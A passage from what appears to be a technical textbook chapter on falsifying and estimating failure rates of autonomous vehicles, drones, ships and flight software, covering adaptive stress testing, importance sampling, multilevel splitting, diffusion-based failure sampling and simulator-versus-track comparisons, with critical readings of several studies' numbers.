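Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving program on a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements. In the first two scenarios, one pedestrian started 2 or 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane. In the third, two pedestrians walked from opposite sides.

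| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Score, tree search | Score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 0.02 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found better-scoring collisions in all three scenarios, partly because tree search couldn't switch off the sensor noise, which added a small penalty at every step. When the researchers recalculated tree search's scores without the noise, the scores improved to −71, −15 and −104, but deep learning still did better.

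The comparison of effort is less clear. Koren and colleagues state that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps as tree search, but they first multiplied the tree-search averages by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. The table shows the averages for a single run, in which tree search needed far fewer steps than deep learning in the second scenario. Even after the multiplication, deep learning needed 43 per cent as many steps as tree search there. The tree-search count also stops at the first collision, while the deep-learning count covers the search for a good one.

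The second scenario produced the most useful failure. It took almost no disturbance to make the car hit the pedestrian, because the driving program ignored people until they were in the road. Koren and colleagues blamed the car and suggested that it watch the area beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, they blamed pedestrians who had turned towards the car, and those collisions gave the designer no guidance.

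One proposal is to count only the collisions for which the car is responsible. This requires a formal rule for responsibility, for example that the car is at fault if it could have stopped in time after a pedestrian came into view. The rule determines which failures the search can return, so a badly written rule could hide a real defect.

### When the reward changes the question

The scores in the table measure probability only indirectly. Koren and colleagues penalized each step by $\log(1 + M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from its average in units of its normal spread. In the drone example, $M$ is the size of the push. The total penalty is then 3.67 for four pushes of 1.5 and 1.95 for a single push of 6, so the path that is 730,000 times less likely gets the higher reward. In the study with the recurrent network, Koren and Kochenderfer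 used $M$ itself as the penalty, which gives both paths a total of 6.

For normally distributed disturbances, the correct penalty is $M^2/2$. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a term proportional to the log-probability, although its own crosswalk example still uses $M$. Deep learning therefore found collisions that scored better but may not have been more likely.

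The raw log-density causes a different problem when failures happen at different times. In the drone example, even a step without any push lowers the total log-density by 0.92. Twenty calm steps lower it by 18.4, about as much as one push of 6, so the search favours early failures. If the pushes had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, each calm step would raise the total by 1.38 and the search would favour late failures. Changing the unit of measurement can cause the same reversal. Using $M^2/2$ as the penalty avoids this, because it is zero for a disturbance at its average value.

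Testers sometimes change the reward deliberately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) wanted to find severe failures as well as likely ones. They tested software that converts a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path, and counted a failure when two calculations of a turn's length differed by more than 10 feet. Their reward gives a 2.7-fold increase in this discrepancy as much weight as a factor of $e^{100}$ in likelihood. The search may therefore favor a far less likely case with a larger discrepancy.

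### Thousands of versions of one failure

Moss and colleagues compared four ways of choosing flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with 5,000 runs each. Three generated waypoints and winds from a probability model, and the fourth sampled published routes from a navigation database.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | – |
| Random sampling | 5 | Run 128 |
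| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The first failures show only a modest advantage. The total was large because the tree search, after finding a failure, kept returning to that part of the tree to improve its score. Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures may differ only slightly from one another. Many involved two identical waypoints in a row, so the 4,394 failures might come from only a few defects.

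Adaptive stress testing also found a type of failure that the other methods missed, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one case they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles beyond its intended end. Finding this type of failure is more useful to a developer than finding another duplicate waypoint, because a simple check for duplicates would not prevent it.

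The cross-entropy method started from a distribution with waypoints much closer together, so its failures were extremely unlikely under the original model. Moss and colleagues report that the failures from adaptive stress testing were about 13 times as likely as those from random sampling. However, their printed formula divides one logarithm by another, which would not give a ratio of likelihoods, so the figure is hard to interpret.

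The database result limits what the other three results show about ordinary flights. The database routes never came close to a failure, and Moss and colleagues treat them as a proxy for real use. They also tested the path predictor alone, and say that developers would have to run each failure through the full flight-management system to learn how it affects a flight.

### Ships that change course

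Sitorus and colleagues applied the method to a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. They built the simulation from separately compiled models of the hull, engine, rudder and other parts (co-simulation). The search had access to only some of the simulation's internal values, so they used a recurrent network to retain information from earlier observations.

The network controlled two other ships. In earlier studies, the search set a ship's acceleration at fixed intervals, which could produce jerky courses and relentless pursuit. Here the network set a new waypoint only when a ship reached its current one, with at most five waypoints per ship and a limit on each change of direction. These rules make the courses more plausible without requiring a detailed model of how captains steer.

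Sitorus and colleagues trained three learning algorithms five times each and measured how often each one caused a collision in 100 traffic situations. Recurrent PPO, which has memory, averaged 66.8 per cent, ordinary PPO 65.2 per cent, and SAC 51.8 per cent. The difference between the two versions of PPO is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that memory helped, because ordinary PPO's five results ranged from 58 to 71 per cent. Recurrent PPO was more consistent, with results between 64 and 69 per cent.

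All 100 situations were also used in training, so the percentages don't show how well the networks would do in new traffic. The study also didn't compare the networks with random waypoints. The avoidance system was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers expected two ships to exploit.

The network caused far fewer collisions after a small change to the tested system. When the researchers made the ship avoid others by turning to port instead of starboard, the collision rate fell from 68 to 19 per cent. Further training on both versions raised the rate to 55 per cent. A drop in failures after a software update may therefore mean only that the old attacks no longer work. The tester has to retrain the search before concluding that the update made the system safer.

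The reward in this study also departs from the original formulation. It penalises abrupt course changes and rewards courses that would intercept the tested ship, but it does not model how often real ships behave in these ways. The resulting counterexamples have fairly smooth courses, but the study gives no basis for calling them the most likely collisions at sea.

### What one path leaves out

Even with the correct reward, the ranking of failures depends on the disturbance model. The pedestrians in the crosswalk study keep a steady course on average, whatever the car does, but real pedestrians may stop when they see a car coming. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest more realistic models. A poor model can put failures in the wrong order for repair, but the failures are still valid because anyone can replay them in the simulator.

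*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* points out that finding the most likely failure gives an upper bound on the probability of each other failure. This doesn't limit their combined probability. The bound also requires the search to have found the true maximum, and the paper warns that the method can settle on a local one.

The density of the best path does not give the probability of failure. In the drone example, the four pushes together reach 6 about once in 740 flights, and the best path has a density of about 0.0003. If the flight had 100 steps and the wall were 30 away, the drone would still hit the wall about once in 740 flights, but the density of the best path would be about $10^{-42}$. Lee and colleagues report a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one near mid-air collision and describe it as an unnormalised measure. Such a density can help rank similar paths, but it does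 not measure how often the event happens.

The most likely failure can also stay the same while the probability of failure changes. Suppose gusts tend to persist, so that any two of the drone's four pushes have a correlation of 0.5. The most likely failure is still four pushes of 1.5, but the drone now hits the wall about once in 35 flights instead of once in 740. To measure that difference, a tester has to sample many failures and weight each by its probability.

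## Estimating how often a system fails

A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely such failures are. Suppose a drone hits a wall whenever a gust of wind, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeds some limit, and a falsifier returns a gust of 4.5. The limit could be 3, which one gust in 740 exceeds, or 4.4, which one in 185,000 exceeds.

The failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that a disturbance drawn from the tester's model $p$ causes a failure, so it depends on both $p$ and the system. If the limit is 4 and the gusts have a standard deviation of 1, the drone crashes in about 3.2 of 100,000 flights. If the standard deviation is 1.25, it crashes in about 69. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues assume that the tester knows $p$, and warn that a difference between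 $p$ and the real environment could lead to overconfidence.

### Plain and weighted sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws $N$ disturbances from $p$ and reports the share that fail. Its relative standard error, the typical error as a fraction of the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - P_{\text{fail}}}{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

For the drone with a limit of 4, estimating the failure rate with an error of 10 per cent takes about 3.2 million simulations. At a minute each, they would take six years on one computer.

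Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, which produces more failures. It then corrects for this by giving each draw a weight, $w = p/q$. If the proposal is a normal distribution centred at 4, with the same standard deviation of 1, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x},$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i > 4\}\; e^{8-4x_i}.$$

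About half the draws now cause a crash, but each crash has a small weight, such as 0.00015 for a gust of 4.2 or 0.000006 for a gust of 5. The squared weights average $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$ over all draws, with safe draws counted as zero, and $P_{\text{fail}}^2$ is $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$. The relative variance of a single draw is therefore about $5.5 - 1 = 4.5$, so 450 draws give a relative standard error of 10 per cent.

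The number of draws saved depends on the proposal. Centring it at 6 would produce more crashes but require about 3,200 draws, because the gusts just above 4, which make up most of the failure probability, would be rare and have large weights. The ideal proposal is $p$ restricted to the failures and rescaled. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so one draw would be enough, but writing this proposal down requires knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$.

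### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, introduced earlier for search, can approximate the ideal proposal if it weights each kept run by $p/q$ when refitting its distribution. These weights make the refitted proposal follow the original disturbance distribution near the failure region.

In the drone example, the method starts with gusts centred at 0 and keeps the strongest tenth of each batch. With large batches and a fixed standard deviation, the centre moves to 1.75 and then to 3.32. In the third batch, more than a tenth of the gusts exceed 4, so the method keeps all the crashes, moves the centre to 4.23 and stops refitting. It then estimates the failure probability from a fresh batch drawn from the last proposal.

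The method can only fit the kind of distribution the tester has chosen, often a normal distribution or a mixture of a few. It can also produce a proposal that almost never draws some failures, which then get very large weights when they are drawn. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies the method to language models, limits the weights by drawing some samples from $p$ itself. If 10 per cent of the draws come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10.

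### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It does not need a formula for the proposal:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances from $p$, simulate them, and rank the runs by robustness.
2. Set a level that the lowest tenth of the runs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until the batch is full again.
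4. Change each copy slightly at random and simulate it. Reject any change that takes the run back above the level. Accept the others with a probability that depends on their density under $p$. Repeat this several times so that the copies spread out.
5. Return to step 2 with a lower level. Once at least a tenth of the runs fail, stop and multiply the fractions from all the levels.

For the drone, the levels are gusts of about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32 per cent of gusts above 3.72 also exceed 4, so the estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.32 = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. With 1,000 runs per batch and ten changes to each copy, this takes 41,000 simulations, far more than the 450 weighted draws. However, the weighted draws required knowing where to centre the proposal.

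*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) cites advice to keep 10 to 30 per cent of the runs at each level. Keeping fewer makes each level harder to estimate, and keeping more requires more levels. The copies also resemble the runs they came from, so 1,000 copies contain less information than 1,000 independent runs.

### Neural bridge sampling

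Sinha and colleagues replace the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty. Each intermediate distribution has a density proportional to

$$p(\mathbf{x})\; e^{-\beta \max(\rho(\mathbf{x}),\,0)}.$$

Here $\rho(\mathbf{x})$ is the robustness of the run that the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ produce. When $\beta$ is zero, this is the original distribution. As $\beta$ grows, safe runs become less probable and the distribution concentrates on failures. Because the penalty is gradual, the method can use the gradient of the robustness to move samples towards failure, whereas splitting relies on random changes.

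The method uses samples from each pair of neighbouring distributions to estimate the fraction of total probability that remains from one to the next, then multiplies these fractions. The estimates are accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap. A neural network called a normalising flow therefore learns to transform each distribution into roughly the same standard shape, which increases the overlap.

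Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the square root of the mean squared relative error.

| Problem | True probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling without the network | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failure regions in two dimensions | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
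| Neural controller for a car on a hill | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |

On the first problem, plain sampling's budget was too small to produce even one failure on average, so it usually returned an estimate of zero, which is an error of 100 per cent. On the car problem, splitting did worse than plain sampling because the failure region is thin and irregular, and small random changes rarely stay inside it. The comparison somewhat favours the bridge methods because it counts a simulation that also returns a gradient as a single simulation. Many simulators cannot return gradients, so the tester has to fit a surrogate model.

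The researchers estimated the probability of a very low score for two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car from images. The networks had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the probability was about 25 in a million for the first and 9.5 in a million for the second. An engineer comparing only average scores would have had no reason to prefer the second network.

### Dense reinforcement learning

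Long traffic simulations make the weights harder to control. If the tester changes how other drivers behave at every step, the weight of a run is a product of hundreds of ratios, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) addresses this by changing the other drivers' behavior only at critical moments.

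The method started with a model of normal traffic built from recorded driving. In the tests, other vehicles followed this model nearly all the time, so most steps left the weight unchanged. When a formula indicated that a crash was possible within about a second, a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous vehicle would make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

Training used only these critical moments. The algorithm removed all other steps from the record and connected the remaining ones, so that the reward at the end of a run reached the decisions that mattered. In 400-metre tests on a two-lane road, this removed 99.78 per cent of steps. The reward favoured policies that reduced the variance of the final estimate over policies that caused as many crashes as possible.

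The simulated car crashed in 0.32 per cent of these tests, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. To estimate the crash rate to within plus or minus 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, plain sampling needed 190 million tests, while the new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

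Feng and colleagues claimed an acceleration of $10^3$ to $10^5$ times. Their highway simulations support the lower figure, with ratios between 940 and 2,300. The higher figure comes from test-track experiments with a simplified traffic model. Both figures count only the tests needed after training, and the training itself used 500 processor cores. A team that tests many versions of a car can spread that computation across them, and the trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining.

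### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a more flexible generator. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from its training examples in small steps, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. In their method, DiFS, the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the tester can ask for a sequence with a given robustness:

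1. Draw disturbances from $p$, simulate them, and train the model on the disturbances and their robustness. Set a threshold at a low quantile of the robustness values.
2. Choose target values evenly at random between the threshold and failure, and have the model generate a disturbance sequence for each.
3. Simulate these sequences and record their actual robustness.
4. Add them to the data, lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new batch, and retrain on the runs with low robustness.
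5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

In the experiments, each round used 10,000 simulations, and the threshold was the median or the 30 per cent quantile. The hardest problem had 1,200 dimensions, which were the errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps. The readings went to a system meant to stop an F-16 from hitting the ground. Random errors caused a crash in about one in 9,000 runs, while 69 per cent of the error sequences that DiFS generated after training caused one.

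To test whether these crashes were representative, the researchers collected 1,000 true failures by plain sampling and measured coverage, the share of them with a generated failure nearby. DiFS reached 98 per cent, the cross-entropy method 34 per cent, and adaptive stress testing 0.2 per cent. Adaptive stress testing looks for one likely failure, so low coverage is expected. In July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applied adaptive stress testing and DiFS to a commercial autonomous truck.

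DiFS does not produce a failure probability by itself. Estimating one would require weighting each generated sequence by $p/q$, where $q$ is the density the diffusion model assigns to that sequence. Delecki and colleagues mention that such densities could potentially be computed, but they report no probability estimates from DiFS.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to varying starting conditions. A simulated car approaches a four-way intersection from the south and receives noisy measurements of another vehicle's position and speed. The researchers trained a separate model for each road the other vehicle could come from, and ran a computer cluster for three weeks to find true failures for comparison.

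| Other vehicle comes from | Failures with random noise | Failures, diffusion | Failures, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 in a million | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | – |
| North | 757 in a million | 0.5% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |
| West | 22 in a million | 0.9% | 0.7% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 93 in a million | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |

The diffusion model did best in the south scenario, where plain sampling had needed 707 million simulations to find 1,028 failures. In the north, after 90 hours of training, it found failures only about six times as often as random noise. In the west, most true failures had no generated failure nearby. Like DiFS, the study samples failures without estimating their probability.

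The researchers also set the noise extremely high so that it would cause a measurable number of failures. Its standard deviation is about 2.6 units, and a lane is 0.04 units wide. If both figures use the same scale, a typical error in position is about 65 lane widths, so we can infer little about a real car from the failure rates.

### Missed failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct way of failing. If a proposal misses one, the estimate is too low but looks precise. Suppose the drone also hits a second wall when a gust is below −3.5. This happens in 23 of 100,000 flights, so the total failure probability is about 26 in 100,000.

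A tester who still draws 450 gusts from a normal distribution centred at 4 will almost certainly get the old answer, 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 10 per cent. This estimate is too low by a factor of eight because it misses the failures below −3.5. The chance that even one of the 450 draws falls there is about one in 70 billion. If one did, its weight would be at least 3.6 billion, and the estimated probability would be in the millions. The estimator is still unbiased in the mathematical sense, which requires only that the proposal can produce every failure, but its average over all possible repetitions is correct only because it includes these draws, which no tester will see.

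A proposal that mixes two normal distributions, centred at 4 and −3.5, solves the problem. If half the draws come from each, about 680 draws give a relative standard error of 10 per cent. But the tester has to know about the second wall to build this proposal, and adaptive methods can miss it. When the first rounds contain more near misses in one direction, the cross-entropy method moves its proposal that way, and splitting may discard every run heading for the other wall. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions in which the iterations can easily miss the third.

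Feng and colleagues found a related problem in training. When their network controlled the traffic it learned from, it could not learn about crashes it never caused, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected training data with a fixed policy that made a hostile move with 1 per cent probability.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which falls when a few draws carry most of the weight. For the drone's crashes, it is about 82 with or without the second wall, because it depends only on the draws the tester has. Another check is whether the weights of all draws, including safe ones, average about 1, as they should. Here the average is typically around 0.1, which correctly indicates that the proposal has barely sampled most of the original distribution. But the average is also low when there is only one wall and the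 estimate is right.

Repeating the whole procedure from different starting points is more informative. If some repetitions give a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 and others 23 in 100,000, all with small error bars, the two groups have probably found different failure regions. Increasing the sample size can also expose the error. Helal and Elvira report that, on a problem with three failure regions, the error of a method with a single proposal fell only from 84 per cent with 50 samples per round to 73 per cent with 200. Quadrupling the samples would have halved a purely random error. Their own method's error fell from 28 to 21 per cent with two proposals and from 16 to 4 per cent with four, probably because two proposals could not cover three regions.

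A tester can check the estimate with a separate plain sample, which doesn't depend on the proposal. In 13,000 ordinary flights, the drone has a 95 per cent chance of hitting the second wall at least once. If the estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 were right, the tester would expect only 0.4 crashes in those flights, so three or four would show that the estimate had missed something. This check works only for failure modes common enough to appear in a sample of practical size. For rarer modes, counterexamples from a falsifier can help. If the proposal would almost never generate a known counterexample, it has missed that part of the failure region.

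*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees generally require bounded weights. Drawing a tenth of the samples from $p$ bounds the weights, but the guaranteed interval may then be much wider than the interval calculated from the observed weights.

### Covering more failures with few tests

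Thousands of simulations may be feasible when thousands of tests on the real system are not. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine a proxy that is easier to run, such as a simulator, with a few tests of the target system. Their method first selects scenarios unlike those already tested. It then predicts how badly the target would do in each, tests it in a varied batch of those where it is likely to fail, and updates the predictions.

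The prediction uses a control variate, a related quantity that is cheaper to measure:

$$\hat\mu = \bar y_{\text{target}} + \beta\,(\bar y_{\text{proxy, extra}} - \bar y_{\text{proxy, paired}}).$$

Suppose the average severity in a group of similar scenarios is 0.5 on the target and 0.3 on the proxy, and many extra proxy runs average 0.4. The paired scenarios were milder than usual, so with $\beta = 0.8$ the estimate rises to $0.5 + 0.8(0.4 - 0.3) = 0.58$. The method sets $\beta$ from the correlation between the two systems. To save tests, it takes the target values from a surrogate fitted to earlier target tests.

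In one experiment, the proxy was a simulated four-legged robot and the target was a real one. The researchers ran 30 tests on the real robot, ten of them chosen at random, to find commands that it followed badly. About 20 per cent of the tests produced errors in the most severe category, compared with none for a competing method. Each method was run only twice, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

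A larger comparison used real road images as the target and synthetic copies as the proxy. Failures above a severity of 0.5 made up 24 per cent of the tests with the proxy, compared with 14 per cent when the surrogate supplied the same number of extra samples instead. The proxy helped little on a set of driving scenarios where the correlation was only about 0.15.

In the image experiment, removing the two steps that promote variety raised the share of failures from 24 to 32 per cent but lowered the coverage score, based here on the distance between failures, from 0.78 to 0.48. Neither percentage is a failure rate, because the method chooses its tests deliberately and does not weight them. To estimate the rate, a tester could place one proposal distribution at each kind of failure found and then draw weighted samples from the mixture.

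## Tests on tracks and on commercial vehicles

A simulated counterexample shows that the software fails in the simulator. Engineers have to drive the real vehicle to find out whether it fails too, and on a closed track they can do this with a soft dummy in place of a pedestrian. Track time is expensive, so they can test only a handful of the thousands of cases that a simulator can run.

### A pedestrian who hesitates

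In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests, both failures and passes, on a track in Concord, California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's neural networks detect obstacles in laser scanner (LiDAR) data. The researchers scanned the site and built a copy in a simulator, so the simulated and real cars drove on the same streets with the same map.

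In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement was $\mathbf{G}(\text{distance} > 2.5)$, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre and the side only 0.95 metres, so a violation at the front is much closer to a collision than one at the side.

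The researchers drew 1,294 cases at random from the program, and about 2 per cent violated the requirement in simulation. They then used the robustness values to choose seven cases for the track: two failures (F1 and F2), three passes close to failing cases (M1 to M3), and two passes whose neighbours also passed (S1 and S2). They left out a second group of failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

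| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

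Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on simulated passes, 14 were safe. If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight less than once in 100 experiments. The simulator therefore helped the researchers find dangerous tests. It is much less certain how often simulated failures recur in real tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate, based on five out of eight, is about 24 to 91 per cent, and even that interval assumes the runs are independent, although they repeat only two cases. All 23 runs used the same junction, the same kind of pedestrian and the same version of Apollo.

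The 14 safe runs are less reassuring than they seem because passes were so common in simulation. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 unsafe cases, compared with only about 16 among the 26 or so simulated failures. The true share is probably lower than one in 15, since the researchers chose three of the five passing cases for being close to failures. But most of the real failures could still be among the cases that passed in simulation.

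A case's margin in simulation was a poor guide to its safety on the track. M3 passed in simulation with a larger margin than S1, yet M3 produced the unsafe run on the track. The researchers had classed M3 as marginal because nearby cases failed in simulation. S1's nearby cases were safe, but it still came within 0.29 metres of a violation in one track run.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data and identified a probable cause for each unsafe run. In four of them, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The collision and the other unsafe run of F1 had different causes, though both repeated the same case. A failure on the track therefore doesn't confirm that the simulator revealed the right fault,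 and an engineer should compare the simulation and track records before making repairs.

### How far the trajectories differed

Some of the differences came from staging the tests. The dummy's platform could not start automatically, so an operator started it by hand when a countdown ended. To separate staging errors from simulator errors, the researchers extracted the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times with those timings.

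The car's trajectories were compared using two measures. The Skorokhod distance is the worst deviation in space or time, so a detour of 1 metre at a single point and a delay of 1 second throughout both give a distance of 1. Dynamic time warping gives an average deviation, which a brief detour barely changes. The Skorokhod distance was 5.1 to 10.9 between the real and simulated trajectories, and 1.1 to 3.7 among repeated simulations of the same run. The average deviation was 0.9 to 1.4 between the real and simulated trajectories, and 0.2 to 0.4 among the repeated simulations.

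A proven limit on the Skorokhod distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the real car if the simulated margin were large enough to absorb the deviation. The largest margin among the seven cases was 3.45 metres, smaller than any of the measured deviations. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator produced broadly similar runs but was not accurate enough to support guarantees.

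The simulator is deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. F1 failed in simulation by only 0.27 metres and might have passed if simulated again. Repeating a simulation before booking the track takes little work compared with the track tests, for which eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

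### Where mismatches come from

A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors detect, how the vehicle moves, how long the software takes, or what other people do. Each kind of error can produce a false alarm (a simulated failure that would not happen on the road) or hide a real failure. The table gives an example of each.

| Source of mismatch | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor rendering | The simulated laser scan has too few points, and the network misses a pedestrian it would detect on the road | The rendered images lack the glare that would hide the pedestrian |
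| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones | The simulated tyres grip better than real tyres on a wet slope |
| Timing | A slow test computer delays the software's response | The simulator pauses until the software finishes, which hides a delay in the car's own computer |
| Other road users | A simulated pedestrian walks into a car that a person would avoid | Real pedestrians sometimes turn back halfway, but simulated ones never do |

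Small errors can change the outcome of a test. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 2 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is nearly the whole margin by which M2 passed in simulation. In the track experiment, the simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

Testers usually discover a false alarm when they repeat a simulated failure on the track and the car behaves safely. A missed failure is harder to discover because it is one of many simulated passes, and testers repeat few of those with a real vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compared virtual and physical tests of a small-scale self-driving car, found that some failures of the driving network appeared only in the physical tests. The real car also tended to stray further from its intended path, probably because of changing light, friction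 and mechanical delays.

To find such failures at lower cost, *Mind the Gap!* recommends measuring the network's uncertainty during simulated runs. Testers would then take the scenarios that succeeded in simulation and repeat them on the physical car, starting with those where the network was least certain. This should help with borderline cases, but it gives low priority to scenarios in which the network is confident and wrong.

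Learned simulators, such as the camera models described earlier, can cause false alarms through their own prediction errors. They are most reliable in situations similar to their training data, but a falsifier searches for unusual ones, so good average accuracy on recorded drives would not rule out such false alarms. Engineers could test a learned simulator by replaying physical runs in it, as in the track experiment, but those runs would have to include situations like those where the search found failures.

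### A commercial truck planner

Apollo failed in about one in 50 simulated cases, so random sampling was enough to find its failures. Commercial driving software may fail much less often. The July 2026 study *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, by researchers at Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, tested a commercial truck planner entirely in simulation. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway.

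The only disturbance was an error in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, drawn at each time step from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation along the road was 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The sideways standard deviation started at 0.2 metres. The researchers compared plain Monte Carlo sampling with adaptive stress testing and DiFS, the diffusion method that samples varied failures.

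| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | None | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both guided methods found collisions, while plain sampling found none, and they used fewer simulations even with their training runs included. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40 per cent of runs under the same plain sampling.

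Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failures, but its disturbances were far less likely than those from DiFS. One reason, according to the study, is that the trained search first moved the other vehicle's perceived position to the right, although the collision requires the truck to perceive it too far to the left. The search was also very sensitive to its settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001 it caused a collision in 96 per cent of runs, but with half that rate it did so in only 3 per cent. A tester who had tried only the lower rate might have thought the planner was resilient when the search was just weak.

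Nine of the 300 DiFS runs ended in a collision. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid it. The study classes the other five as planner failures, but the planner was receiving false positions in those runs too. The truck could physically have stopped in those five runs, but the classification does not establish whether the planner responded badly to the information it had.

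The researchers then used principal component analysis (PCA), which VerifAI also supports, to find the main patterns of variation in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, each represented as a list of position errors, one per time step. They grouped the patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, which suggests that errors at that point matter most.

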